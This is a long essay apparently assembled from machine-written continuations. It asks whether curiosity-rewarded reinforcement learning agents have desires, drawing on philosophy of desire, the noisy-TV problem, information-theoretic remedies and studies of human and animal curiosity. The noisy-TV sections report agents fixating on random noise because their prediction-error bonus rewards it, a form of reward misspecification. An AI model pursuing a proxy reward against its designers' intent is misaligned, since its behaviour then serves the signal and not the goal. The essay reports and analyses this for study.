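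A third approach ties desire to what seems good. If wanting to explore means believing that exploring is good, an agent with no concept of goodness cannot want to explore. David Lewis also showed that equating desire with belief in this way leads to inconsistencies in standard decision theory. Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie avoid Lewis's argument by treating desire as an appearance of goodness, which is more like perception than belief. An agent's value estimates might be a primitive version of this, since they make some places stand out as better. But these estimates are forecasts of reward, and it is unclear why such a forecast should count as an appearance of goodness. Rats are also a problem for the approach, because they evidently want to get away from cats but do not seem to represent anything as good. Revising the approach to grant rats desires might also grant them to some curious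 agents.

Under holistic theories, a creature desires something if it shows enough of the usual signs, such as acting to get it, enjoying it, attending to it and judging it good. A curious agent shows some of these signs, but the theories rarely specify how many are enough.

### Whether the agent represents its bonus

Even if Schroeder is right about desire, the agent must still represent what it is rewarded for, and the way many agents receive reward makes it doubtful that they do. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin considers a neural network that learns by trial and error without a world model, and quotes the researcher Andy Han's summary: "Models don't see reward". The network turns an input into an output in a single run, called a forward pass. The training code then uses the reward to adjust the weights, so the reward makes no difference to how the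 network processed that input.

Butlin's point is about experiences that feel good or bad, but it also matters for desire. In random network distillation, for example, separate code calculates the bonus from the imitator's error and adjusts the network that picks the actions. That network doesn't have to represent unfamiliarity. It may only have acquired a tendency to press the jump button when the screen looks a certain way.

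A defender of the argument can count the imitator and the training code as parts of the agent. For Schroeder, it is enough that a representation of the thing contributes to the learning signal, even if the part of the brain that chooses actions does not represent the reward. The imitator's error arguably is such a representation of unfamiliar screens. However, engineers often stop training once an agent performs well enough, and then neither the imitator nor the code that calculates the bonus needs to run. On this wider definition of the agent, it would lose its desire when training stopped, even though it went on behaving exactly as before.

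Butlin also gives cases that the argument about forward passes does not rule out. In algorithm distillation, a network receives a record of earlier observations, actions and rewards, so it can connect a reward with what led to it and change what it does next. The Go program AlphaGo has a network that evaluates possible future positions during play and makes moves towards the better ones more likely, without any reward arriving. DQN, the Atari agent, outputs a value for each action, but Butlin finds these outputs more like feelings of motivation than like pleasant or unpleasant experiences, because they end the process of evaluation instead of feeding into further thought. That counts against such experiences in DQN but not obviously against desire, which is closely related to motivation.

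Training with rewards might also leave a representation behind in a network that never receives the reward as an input. Han, David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov trained language models in a maze designed to carry no particular meaning, and extracted patterns of internal activity associated with rewarded and punished routes. According to AI Beat's *RL recruits welfare axis* (2026), they concluded that the training had recruited a contrast between reward and punishment that the models already had, rather than creating a new one. An Atari agent that starts from random weights has nothing comparable to recruit, so the result does not directly apply to it.

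The methods used to study preferences in language models might still carry over to curious agents. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained simple predictors, called probes, to predict a model's choice between two tasks from its internal activity, and found a pattern that tracked its preferences. A similar probe could look for expected novelty inside a curious agent. Because a probe can pick up a neutral description as easily as an evaluation, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* combines probing with steering, in which researchers alter the internal activity and check whether the choices change.

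### Repeating what worked and planning for information

A system might count as an agent without having any desires. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) sets two conditions for minimal agency. The system must respond selectively to its inputs as a result of learning, and the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value. Learning is sensitive to instrumental value if it makes use of how outputs affect later inputs and serves to increase some kind of feedback over a whole stretch of interaction.

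AlexNet, a program that learned to label photographs, fails the test for agency because its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. DQN passes because it learns to take actions that earn nothing now but lead to points later. A program that only chooses between slot machines and learns which pays best also fails because its choices never change the situation it faces. Such a program can still get a count-based bonus for trying machines it has rarely chosen, so an intrinsic reward alone does not make something an agent.

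The curious Atari agents count as agents on Butlin's account because their learning serves to increase the feedback they receive, which here is the bonus. They remain agents after training stops because their actions still result from that learning. But a copy that learned to imitate a curious agent's moves from examples of correct answers would not be an agent, even if it behaved identically.

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) describes a more demanding form of agency, arguing that agents that use a model of their environment to search ahead are capable of what may reasonably be called acting for reasons. R-Max, an algorithm he discusses in the earlier paper, keeps tables of where each action leads and what reward to expect there. It adds up the expected reward for every sequence of actions up to a fixed length, then takes the first action in the sequence with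 the highest total. Haas describes a similar division in animals and people between a habit system, which repeats actions that have led to reward in a given context, and a goal-directed system, which considers possible outcomes as a chess player does.

Two curious agents at the same junction could therefore turn right for different reasons. One has a high stored value for turning right because right turns led to unfamiliar squares in the past. The other predicts what it would observe in each arm and chooses the arm where it would find out more. It cannot predict the surprise itself, since it would then not be surprised, but it can predict how uncertain it will be. If two pictures are equally likely to be behind a door, as far as it knows, it can expect 1 bit of surprisal from opening the door. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model the outcomes of possible actions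 as the essence of agency, which would exclude the agent with only a stored value. Butlin's less demanding standard seems better for describing what learning does, but the case that the planning agent wants information is much stronger.

Even planning towards a goal may not be enough for a desire. Sorbonne Université's *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* summarizes a further argument by Butlin, who uses Radioman to show that a goal can be too isolated to be a desire. Butlin adds that desires must take part in practical reasoning, and that an agent must acquire and revise them in ways that tend to make them fit together. A common reward signal can make desires fit together, and an agent with a bonus has one, since its learning algorithm uses the sum of points and novelty. Frustration that prompts an agent to revise its aims can also do this, as can reflection on which aims to endorse, but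 standard reinforcement learning provides for neither. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini require less for desire and conclude that some existing software agents plausibly have desires. Butlin's extra conditions might also describe typical human desires without being necessary for desire as such.

### Whether only living things can want

A more general objection is that only living systems can have interests, because they must keep themselves alive. An animal that never finds food dies, whereas a curious agent that never finds another new screen loses only reward. *Desire homuncularism* develops the related idea that complex desires about the world must grow out of simpler ones. Systems such as AlphaGo seem to lack these simpler desires, so they have no "skin in the game" and do not really care about winning.

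Butlin replies that animals also have good and bad experiences connected with things outside themselves, such as reproduction, which does not keep the animal alive. Experience depends on internal processes, and a machine could replicate the ones behind those experiences. This reply works less well for desire, because what a creature wants may depend partly on its history. On Butlin's own account of agency, two systems with the same behaviour can differ in whether they are agents because their histories differ. But a curious agent has a history of learning, and Butlin holds that learning, like natural selection, can give a system goals. The objection therefore needs a reason why only a history of staying alive counts.

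### Telling a desire from a bonus

Suppose an agent has learned to turn right at a junction because the right arm leads to a room of pictures it has never seen. Three tests would help to show whether it wants to see something new or is only following a habit:

1. **Flexible pursuit.** Block the right arm and open a longer way round that the agent already knows from other trips. If it wants to see the pictures, it should take the new route without having to earn the bonus there first. The change has to be unlike anything in training, since an agent that has practised thousands of detours may have a habit for detours too.
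2. **Trade-off against other ends.** Put points in the left arm and vary how many. An agent that wants both should give up the pictures once the points are high enough, including at prices it never met in training. Avoiding the coin in the Agent57 example would not be enough, because a fixed weight on novelty during training could produce that behaviour as a habit.
3. **Change when the outcome loses its worth.** Show the agent the same pictures somewhere else until they are completely familiar, then return it to the junction with learning switched off. If it was turning right in order to see something new, it should lose interest in the right arm. If it has only a stored value for turning right, it will turn right as before.

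Psychologists use the third test on rats. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then make the food unappealing, for example by pairing it with illness. No food arrives when the rat next presses the lever, so it cannot learn anything new from the results. If it presses less, it must be taking into account what the food is now worth. Butlin's *Why Hunger is not a Desire* (2017) draws on related experiments to separate desires from basic drives such as hunger, a distinction that Schroeder's theory does not draw as sharply.

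These tests matter most on theories that tie desire to action and belief. On Schroeder's theory, an agent could fail all three and still have a desire, because desire depends on whether a representation of novelty drives the agent's learning, however rigid the resulting behaviour. On a pleasure-based theory, passing all three does not guarantee that an agent wants anything.

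## The noisy-TV problem and what a curiosity-rewarded agent is after

Even if an agent passes these tests, it may be unclear what it wants. An agent that wanted surprises and one that wanted knowledge would often behave alike, because an agent can usually learn about the things it cannot yet predict. They should behave differently around irreducible noise, which stays unpredictable however much the agent learns. Agents rewarded for prediction error tend to fixate on sources of such noise. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after the example of an agent that never stops watching a television showing static.

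### Televisions in mazes

Burda and colleagues did not see the problem in their game experiments, so they built a maze to produce it. The maze had nine rooms, and the agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal in the room furthest from the start. The agent never reached the goal without curiosity, but with a prediction-error bonus it usually learned to get there every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents still reached the goal reliably after enough training.

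A better world model would not end the fixation. If a television has ten equally likely channels, the best possible prediction gives each a probability of one in ten, so every change of channel has a surprisal of about 3.3 bits. A corridor that the world model predicts perfectly has a surprisal of zero. Burda and colleagues add that this can happen without true randomness, because a world model that is too simple, learns badly or receives too little information about its surroundings will also keep making errors. *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a curious warehouse robot that keeps watching other robots because it does not understand what they are trying to do.

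Noise is harder to filter out when the agent controls it. Pathak and colleagues' curiosity module can filter out leaves moving in a breeze. But if the agent controls a television, a new picture shows that it has just changed the channel, so training encourages the encoder to represent the picture.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested several curiosity methods with noise of this kind. In grid mazes with four or six rooms, one action filled about half of the next observation with random values. Agents rewarded for prediction error explored far less when this action was available. In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, an extra action replaced the next frame with randomly chosen photographs. This trapped agents that predicted learned features and agents that used random network distillation. The photographs kept producing new screens, so the imitator network could not learn them all.

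They also found a trap that was already part of the Atari game *Bank Heist*. The player drives through mazes robbing banks, which move to random places whenever the car enters or leaves a maze. An agent with Pathak and colleagues' module drove in and out endlessly while dropping dynamite, because it could predict neither where the banks would appear nor when the dynamite would explode. Most of the other agents in the comparison avoided this trap.

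### Splitting surprisal in two

Elmoznino and colleagues prove a formula that shows what goes wrong. Let $\theta$ stand for the fixed facts about how an environment works, $h$ for everything the agent has observed so far, and $s$ for its next observation. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 p(s \mid h)] = I(s;\theta \mid h) + H(s \mid h,\theta)$$

The left side is the agent's expected surprisal. The first term on the right is the information gain, or how much the observation should change the agent's beliefs about how its environment works. The second is the irreducible noise, the uncertainty about the observation that would remain even if the agent knew exactly how the environment works.

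The formula assumes a world model that makes perfect use of the evidence. The expected surprisal is then the entropy of the next observation. The definition of mutual information splits this entropy into the part that knowing $\theta$ would remove and the part that would remain. An imperfect world model also has some surprisal from its own errors.

Suppose an agent can toss a coin it knows is fair or press a switch it has never tried. It knows the switch always opens the same one of two doors, and considers both equally likely. The first press and every coin toss each have an expected surprisal of 1 bit. The agent learns from the first press which door the switch opens, so the whole bit is information gain and later presses have no surprisal. Every coin toss still gives 1 bit of surprisal, but none of it is information gain because the agent already knows the coin is fair.

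Many observations combine noise and information gain. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. The agent should give heads a probability of 0.75, which makes the expected surprisal 0.81 bits. A toss has 1 bit of noise if the coin is fair and none if it has two heads, so the average noise is 0.5 bits. The other 0.31 bits are information gain.

| Event | Expected surprisal (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Irreducible noise (bits) |
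|---|---|---|---|
| Any toss of a coin known to be fair | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First press of the switch | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Any later press | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First toss of a coin that is fair or two-headed | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.5 |

Elmoznino and colleagues also trained agents on each kind of reward. In one task, the agent chose where to measure an unknown function, and the measurements were noisy in some squares of a checkerboard and clean in others. The agent rewarded for surprisal favoured the noisy squares. During training, its reward rose while its measurements became less useful for working out the function, and they ended up much less useful than measurements made at random. In the code-breaking game *Mastermind*, an agent with the same reward performed close to the best possible when the feedback was reliable, but worse than random guessing when one colour made the feedback unreliable.

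### Remedies and their costs

The obvious remedy is to reward information gain. To calculate it, the agent must assign a probability to every way its environment might work and update them all after each observation. This is easy when the environment is one of two possible coins, but generally intractable when it is rich. Elmoznino and colleagues tried to avoid this calculation by using the predictions of a network that learns from recent observations without changing its weights. They proved that no formula based on finitely many of these predictions gives the information gain in every environment where the current state affects what comes next. The method works better for a series of separate experiments, where each result depends only on the chosen action and on fixed facts.

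Learning progress can be computed without the list of possible environments. It compares the probability the world model gives an observation before and after learning from it. If the doubtful coin lands tails, the probability of tails rises from 0.25 to 0.5, which is 1 bit of progress. If it lands heads, the progress is about 0.15 bits. The average is 0.36 bits, slightly more than the information gain. Elmoznino and colleagues proved that in a series of separate experiments, average learning progress is always at least as large as the information gain, and that the gap closes as evidence accumulates.

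Learning progress is easy to measure badly. Nagel quotes a warning from the roboticists Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan about a robot that stops watching a leaf in the wind and stares at a white wall. Its prediction errors fall sharply, but it has learned nothing. A fair comparison must keep the situation the same and change only the world model. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that a common formula for learning progress may be suboptimal and that agents should use its absolute value instead. One advantage would be that an agent stays interested in places where its predictions have begun to get worse, perhaps because something there has changed.

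*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) uses two networks to compare a world model's old and new errors for the same observation and action. One is the world model, and the other estimates how large an error its previous version would have made. The reward is this estimated old error minus the actual new error, both on a logarithmic scale. With static on the screen, both errors are large but about equal, so the average reward is close to zero.

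They call the method learning-progress monitoring and tested it in a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit. Averaged over three versions of the maze (one without noise, one with a flickering wall and one where standing still brought up random photographs), their agent visited 1,347.6 places, 7.6% more than the next best method. In the version without noise, another method, EDT, was slightly ahead with 1,276.1. EDT rewards an agent for getting far from the states it has already visited in the current episode.

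The difference was larger in *MountainCar*, a simple driving task. Adding noise reduced the share of possible states covered from 76.5% to 67.0% for learning-progress monitoring, and from 90.9% to 12.8% for Pathak and colleagues' module. The remedy therefore explored less than the module when there was no noise to avoid. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Hou and colleagues' agent began to score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed at least twice as many for a similar score. Their proof that the reward tracks information gain assumes that the noise follows a simple bell curve, so the results in games are the main evidence that it works more widely.

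Another remedy is to train several world models and reward the agent where their predictions disagree. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, every model eventually predicts 0.5 for the fair coin. The predictions are still wrong on every toss, but they no longer disagree, so the reward disappears. Training several models takes more computing time than training one. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that disagreement worked in their grid mazes but failed when the noise consisted of random photographs, and did even worse with random pixels. They suspect that it breaks down when a trap contains very many new states.

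Their own remedy is to estimate the noise and subtract it. The world model predicts both the next observation and the squared error of that prediction, and the reward is the actual squared error minus the predicted one. For the coin, the model predicts 0.5, so the squared error is always 0.25. The predicted squared error is also 0.25, so the reward is zero. Agents with this reward explored noisy grid mazes almost as well as mazes without noise.

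However, noise estimates can be unreliable in unfamiliar places, where a curious agent spends much of its time. The method also depends on how easily the world model can treat its errors as noise. When the researchers made this harder, the agent's furthest distance in *Super Mario Bros.* rose to 1,092 units without a television but fell to 451 with one.

### What the fixation shows about the desire

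Suppose an agent does have a desire and spends all its time changing channels. It may have wanted knowledge and made a mistake, or it may have wanted unpredictability and got it. Or the content of its desire may be too indefinite to be either.

We can say that the agent made a mistake only if there is a standard it failed to meet. Nagel, who argues that curiosity aims at knowledge, finds such a standard for animals in natural selection. The body detects thirst through the concentration of ions in the forebrain, but the function of thirst is to keep the whole body's fluids in balance. Similarly, surprise is the signal behind curiosity, but the function of curiosity is to help the animal gain knowledge, and surprise occasionally fails to lead to knowledge. An agent's designer may have wanted it to learn, but that does not make learning the agent's own aim.

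Better evidence would be an agent that estimates how much it could learn and tends to leave the television when that estimate falls. Hou and colleagues saw something similar when they tested the noise-estimating reward on pairs of handwritten digits. At first the reward was higher for unpredictable pairs than for predictable ones, but by about 400 training steps it had fallen to zero for both. An agent that watched noise during the early stage and then left would seem to have misjudged how much it could learn. Plain prediction-error agents have no such estimate, so they are still rewarded for tossing the coin even when their world model correctly represents the outcome as unpredictable.

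Someone who thinks the agent wants knowledge could reply that every toss teaches it how the coin landed, which is the kind of information surprisal measures. If so, watching the television is not a mistake, but the agent's knowledge is very limited, since most of these agents keep no usable record of individual tosses.

To test whether the agent wants unpredictability, we could let it become fully familiar with a fair coin and a fair eight-sided die, then offer it both alongside the untried switch. Each throw of the die has 3 bits of entropy but teaches the agent nothing, so an agent that wants unpredictability should choose the die over the coin and the switch. An agent that wants knowledge should press the switch and then ignore all three. The checkerboard experiment already suggests that the agent wants unpredictability, because its reward rose as its measurements became less informative.

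The decomposition of surprisal also shows how a desire could lack definite content. Without noise, expected surprisal equals information gain at every step, so training rewards an agent equally for pursuing either. Researchers could train many copies from different starting weights in a noise-free game, then switch learning off and let each copy choose between a source of noise and something learnable, both equally unfamiliar. If the copies split, or if their choices depend on something irrelevant such as screen brightness, there is little basis for attributing one desire rather than the other. A consistent choice would suggest that the desire is more definite than the training required.

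Theories of mental content disagree about how to settle such cases. Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan determine what a representation is about from the history that produced it. Nagel mentions Cameron Buckner's objection that such theories have trouble with error and indeterminacy. Buckner instead looks to what a representation would come to indicate after its most likely revisions. His theory is about representations in general, but it can be extended to this case. With more training, a prediction-error agent should get better at finding situations that its world model cannot predict, so on this theory it would want unpredictability. An agent rewarded for learning progress would want learning.

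An agent that still seeks out noise after training around it for a long time most plausibly wants unpredictability. If an agent has never encountered noise, there is a serious possibility that what it wants is indeterminate.

### Why static might not be surprising

Nagel argues that static is rich in information but unsurprising, because nobody has any particular expectation about the next frame, so watching it may not satisfy a desire for surprise at all. This is reasonable for the everyday idea of surprise, but prediction-error agents are rewarded for prediction error instead.

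If a screen has 100 pixels, each black or white with equal probability, every possible picture has a probability of one in 2<sup>100</sup>. Each frame therefore has a surprisal of 100 bits, although no picture violates any expectation. When a lamp that is green 99 times in 100 turns red, the surprisal is only 6.6 bits, but the red light does violate an expectation.

One way to measure the violation is to subtract the agent's expected surprisal from its actual surprisal. The result is zero for every frame of static. For the red light it is about 6.6 bits, because the lamp's expected surprisal is less than 0.1 bits. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' remedy similarly subtracts the expected error from the actual error, so their reward is closer to Nagel's idea of surprise than plain prediction error is.

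A surprise can be a good sign that there is something to learn, but it does not guarantee information gain. If an agent already knows that a lamp turns red one time in a hundred, a red light is surprising but teaches it nothing about how the lamp works.

Nagel accepts that curious agents can get stuck tossing coins or changing channels, and describes these events as mildly surprising. This is hard to reconcile with her account of static, since someone who knows that a coin is fair has no more reason to expect heads than tails. The difference may lie in how people describe what they see. One frame of static looks much like the next to a person, who can always correctly predict "more grey flicker", whereas heads and tails, or a cookery programme and a football match, are easy to tell apart. An agent that predicts pixels has no such coarse description, so static is among the most rewarding things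 it could see.

### How people respond to uncertainty and noise

Nagel points out that people do not usually feel a constant urge to toss coins. They will, however, put up with pain to resolve uncertainty. Scientific American's *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good* describes an experiment with a pile of pens, half of which gave an electric shock when clicked. The researchers told 27 students which pens gave shocks and told another 27 only that some did. When left alone, the students who did not know which pens gave shocks clicked more pens and received more shocks.

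Nagel reports another version in which ten red pens always gave a shock, ten green pens never did, and ten yellow pens were a mix of the two. In four minutes, people clicked an average of 4.16 yellow pens, 1.69 green ones and 1.03 red ones. Hsee and Ruan, who ran these experiments, conclude in *The Pandora Effect* that people have an inherent desire to resolve uncertainty, even when they expect the consequences to be bad. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us*, people who acted to resolve their uncertainty felt worse overall than people who faced none.

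If a yellow pen's battery is either live or dead, the pen is like the untried switch, because one click shows which it is. The experiment therefore does not show that people want noise. A pen that gave shocks at random would test this better, because someone who wanted unpredictability would keep clicking it.

Monkeys come closer to wanting the information that surprisal measures. Nagel cites a study in which they gave up some juice to learn the outcome of a gamble early, although they could not use the information. They gave up the most when the odds were close to even, which is when the outcome's entropy is highest. If they already knew the odds, they learned only how the gamble had turned out this time, not how it worked.

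In many other studies, though, moderate uncertainty is the most attractive. People are most curious about trivia questions when they are moderately confident of the answer, and infants look away from events that are too simple or too complex. Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious U*, review seven theories of this preference and argue that it results from pursuing learning progress. Someone who already knows a subject has little left to learn, and someone who knows nothing about it may be unable to start. On their account, people need not like medium difficulty for its own sake. According to *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, the causal structure of the environment can determine whether high or moderate uncertainty attracts the most curiosity.

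In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) had 382 participants each choose 250 times among four families of cartoon monsters. After each choice, participants guessed which of two foods a monster from that family would like. Three families followed rules of increasing difficulty, while the fourth family's tastes were random and so couldn't be learned. Participants who were free to choose as they liked picked the random family 23.43% of the time, slightly less than an even share. Those told to learn as much as possible for a test picked it 36.92% of the time.

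The people preparing for the test are probably the clearest case of wanting knowledge and making a mistake. They had a reason to learn, and they may have taken their poor results with the random family as a sign that it needed more practice. Even so, the statistical models that best explained people's choices included both learning progress and the rate of correct answers. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues also found that people stayed longer in an environment while they were making more progress there. Both novelty and expected progress influenced where people chose to go next.

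Randomness can hold people's attention for longer when they are looking for something else. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) had 57 people search five times for a goal worth money by clicking through a network of pictures. One turning off the main path led to 50 pictures connected at random. Participants knew there were goals worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the researchers arranged for each person to find the same goal every time.

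People whose goal was worth 2 francs had reason to hope for something better. They kept exploring the random region, and their searches did not get shorter over the last four rounds. An agent seeking information gain would have stopped exploring it. Some people with the 4-franc goal also kept visiting the region, although there was nothing better to find. Poor memory does not seem to explain this, since 30 of the 57 could later draw the whole path to the goal.

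A model that sought novelty matched people's choices better than models that sought surprise or information gain. Because visits to the random region were spread over 50 pictures, each picture stayed relatively rare and the region stayed novel. Modirshanechi and colleagues treat their model, which has about 30 adjustable parameters, as a summary of behaviour rather than a confident account of how people think. They compare visiting the random region to changing channels or scrolling through social media, not to watching static.

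The task may have encouraged this behaviour, because visiting unfamiliar places is a sensible way to look for a better prize. *Novelty is not surprise*, an earlier study with a similar task, also found that novelty explained people's exploration better than surprise did. It suggests that seeking uncertainty might work better than seeking novelty for people asked to make the most accurate map possible.

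## Curiosity as an attitude towards questions

Surprise, novelty and information gain are quantities, and an agent that seeks more of one can get it from many sources. People's curiosity is usually more specific. Someone curious about who won a match will not be satisfied by an equally surprising fact about the weather. Leading philosophical accounts therefore tie curiosity to a question. They disagree about whether a curious creature has to represent the question, or its own lack of knowledge.

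### Wanting to know

The traditional view is that being curious about a question, such as who won, is wanting to know the answer. Haziza (2022), in *Curious to Know*, defends a refined form of this view because the simple form faces three kinds of counterexample. A person might want to know how many stairs a building has only to win a prize, without being curious about it. People can also want to keep knowledge they already have without being curious about it. And someone who has heard that knowing what is inside a box will kill them may be very curious about the contents but not want to know.

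Haziza therefore defines curiosity as an intrinsic desire to come to know, which other desires can outweigh. This excludes the prize-seeker, whose desire is only instrumental, and a person who already knows something, since they cannot come to know it. In the case of the box, the person does want to know, but the desire to stay alive is stronger.

Much of Haziza's evidence comes from ordinary speech. "I know who won, but I'm curious who won" sounds contradictory, which suggests that knowledge ends curiosity. Belief does not seem to end it, since someone holding a lottery ticket can believe, correctly and with good reason, that the ticket lost and still be curious whether it did.

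Haziza also holds that being curious to do something means wanting to do it in order to know something. Suppose Ann is curious to see Bob's new painting. Once she has seen it, she may want to see it again for pleasure, but she is no longer curious to see it unless there is something more to find out. Similarly, people can want to guess the winner, but nobody is "curious to guess". This account fits the way people talk, though that may be poor evidence about what goes on in a rat's mind.

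### Animals without a concept of knowledge

The main objection to this view starts from animals:

1. Many animals are curious.
2. To want to know something, a creature has to represent its own knowledge.
3. Many curious animals cannot do this.
4. Curiosity is therefore not a desire to know.

There is good evidence that animals investigate things for no obvious reward. Nagel describes octopuses that handled plastic toys equally often whether hungry or fed, so they were probably not mistaking the toys for food. Researchers disagree about whether even monkeys can represent states of mind as such.

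Haziza replies that the reasons for calling animals curious are equally good reasons for saying that they want to know things. People say that cats are curious, but they also say that a cat wants to look out of the window, which is a desire about the cat's own perception. A dog may sniff and circle an unfamiliar object as a curious person would, but we would also say that the person wanted to know what the object was. We could call the dog curious and deny that it wants to know only if we already assumed that curiosity and the desire to know are different.

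Haziza also questions the second premise. Both sides agree that a curious animal can detect its own ignorance, act to remove it and stop when it has learned enough. Haziza sees no reason to deny that an agent can have mental states about a condition, whatever concepts it lacks, if it can consistently detect whether the condition holds and reliably brings it about when it does not.

*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* compares curiosity with hunger to resist this kind of conclusion. Hunger makes an animal take in nutrients and goes away once it has, but the animal may represent only the thing in front of it and an urge to eat it. Haziza's standard seems to imply that hunger is a desire for nutrients. Anyone who accepts that can also accept that rats want to know things. If hunger is not a desire for nutrients, then reliably bringing about knowledge is not enough for wanting it.

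### Questions as the content of curiosity

In *Curiosity was framed*, Whitcomb (2010) keeps the idea that curiosity is a desire but gives it a different content. Aristotle had no concept of H2O, but he still wanted H2O when he was thirsty, because he had another concept, water, for the same substance. Curiosity might likewise be a desire for knowledge under some simpler description. Whitcomb doubts this because small children and animals can probably be curious without any concept of knowledge.

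Whitcomb's solution is that the content of curiosity is a question, just as the content of a belief is a proposition. A monkey that is curious about where the food is needs to represent food and places, but not knowledge. Part of the argument is that people express a belief by asserting its content and express curiosity by asking a question.

Whitcomb holds that only knowledge satisfies curiosity. A pill that makes someone feel nourished may stop them eating, but it does not give them the nourishment that hunger is a desire for. Similarly, a false answer can end someone's search without satisfying their curiosity.

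Jane Friedman and, in earlier work, Peter Carruthers treat curiosity as a distinct attitude towards questions rather than a desire to know. On Carruthers's version, a lost bee is in a motivating state with the content *where the hive is*, which sets off looping flights that tend to lead it to the hive.

Haziza's best objection to Whitcomb is that a question alone does not determine what would satisfy a desire. Ann might want to know what Bob is doing, or she might want to see what he is doing. Both desires involve the same question, but a phone call could satisfy only the first. If desires differ only in their contents, the content must include knowing or seeing as well as the question. Friedman and Carruthers can avoid this objection by denying that curiosity is a desire, but then they have to explain why it sounds so odd to say that someone is curious why dogs bark but has no desire to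 know.

### Answering a question by degrees

Infant rats in a new maze run along the corridors, sniff in the corners, and gradually build a map. Their curiosity seems to fade as they learn. But according to *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, a simple question is either answered or not. If a visitor asks "What is near here?", being told that there is a church a block away answers the question. If a rat's curiosity were about the same question, the first corner it explored should satisfy it completely.

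The paper considers the reply that people usually mean more than they literally say. For example, a visitor looking for lunch wants to hear about restaurants, and a longer list answers them more fully. On this reply, a rat's question might be what the main landmarks are, in enough detail to find its way around later. Such a question can have better and worse answers, but it seems too complicated for a rat, let alone a bee.

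Haziza's distinction between two kinds of question suggests a simpler reply. One shop is enough to answer "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?", but "Who came to the party?" can require a complete list. The rat's question may be more like the one about the party. Suppose a maze has four side passages, each open or blocked. There are 16 possible layouts, and checking one passage at a time leaves 8, then 4, then 2, then 1. Every check gives part of the answer to "What is the layout?", but only the last one completes it.

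*Wondering and Epistemic Desires* similarly holds that a poker player who learns that an opponent drew either the ace of spades or the queen of hearts has a partial answer. It defends a weaker link between questions and desire, on which wondering about something requires only a desire to improve one's position on it, for example by understanding the question better. Such a desire can be satisfied a little at a time. A person who passes the time by wondering where the word "power" comes from may not care enough to look it up, but still compares it with the French *pouvoir*.

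Partial satisfaction is therefore not a decisive objection to question-based accounts. The harder problem is how much a rat would have to represent. It would not need to list 16 layouts, because a map with four unmarked passages would be enough, but it would need some way to represent what it has not yet found out.

### Urges to investigate

The motoric theory removes both the question and any thought about knowledge. It explains curiosity as a sequence:

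1. Something the animal cannot recognise or predict produces a signal of ignorance, which can be stronger or weaker.
2. The signal automatically triggers urges to attend, approach, sniff or handle.
3. The animal's brain predicts what those actions will be like, and the prediction makes them attractive.
4. Learning is rewarding, and it weakens the signal and the urges.

Nagel recounts an example from Carruthers's later work, which the motoric theory draws on for its account of the signal. A cat sees a mechanical toy that looks a little like a mouse, a little like a ball and a little like paper on a string. Each resemblance activates a different response, such as pouncing or patting. None of these responses prevails, and a competing group of neurons that represents *not known* makes the cat approach carefully and investigate. This signal is about the cat's ignorance, but the cat does not need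 to understand ignorance.

This theory explains why a rat's interest fades gradually, and it could apply even to insects. It also explains how an animal can weigh curiosity against fear. Someone watching a bear may find it attractive to keep looking and frightening to stay, and the attraction and the fear can compete directly. It is less clear how the question of what the bear will do could itself be attractive or unattractive. The theory can also explain why people look at the aftermath of a car crash that they expect to find horrible, since resisting the urge to look can be unpleasant, like not scratching an itch.

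The account must be extended to cover human curiosity. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* suggests that children learn to ask questions because asking leads to rewarding discoveries, and that success with one topic makes investigating it further attractive. Nagel raises a difficulty for Carruthers that also applies here. Someone who has promised not to open a sealed envelope can grow more curious about it over three days, even though it looks the same throughout. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* concedes that curiosity without an outside trigger is harder to explain, and suggests that it arises as a wandering thought does.

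Two people might also have the same urge to open the envelope, one to find out who sent it and the other to find out whether it contains a cheque. An unsigned cheque with no note would satisfy only the second person. A defender of the motoric theory could reply that their signals of ignorance arise from different sets of possibilities, but a set of possibilities that determines what would end a person's curiosity is very close to a question. The paper dismisses talk of implicit questions as a gloss that adds no explanation, which seems right for the rat pup but less convincing for the people with the envelope.

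### From surprise to knowledge

Nagel holds that an appetite for surprise amounts to a desire for knowledge, because creatures like us learn by correcting wrong predictions. On this view, it is much easier for an animal to want knowledge, since it can feel surprise without being able to think about knowledge.

Nagel uses AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, to explain why satisfying curiosity results in knowledge and not just belief. The program might begin with a poor estimate of a move and win by luck, but millions of varied games would correct that estimate. When its high ranking of a move becomes stable, this is often because the move is the best one. Nagel counts a representation as knowledge when it persists because it is accurate. If any belief could satisfy curiosity, investigating would make animals more decisive without making them more likely to be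 right, which would give them little advantage.

The knowledge can be useful long after an animal acquires it. In one experiment Nagel describes, a noisy remote-controlled car chased rats around an arena with a hidden escape route. Only rats that had grown up with toys and tunnels to explore found their way out within three minutes.

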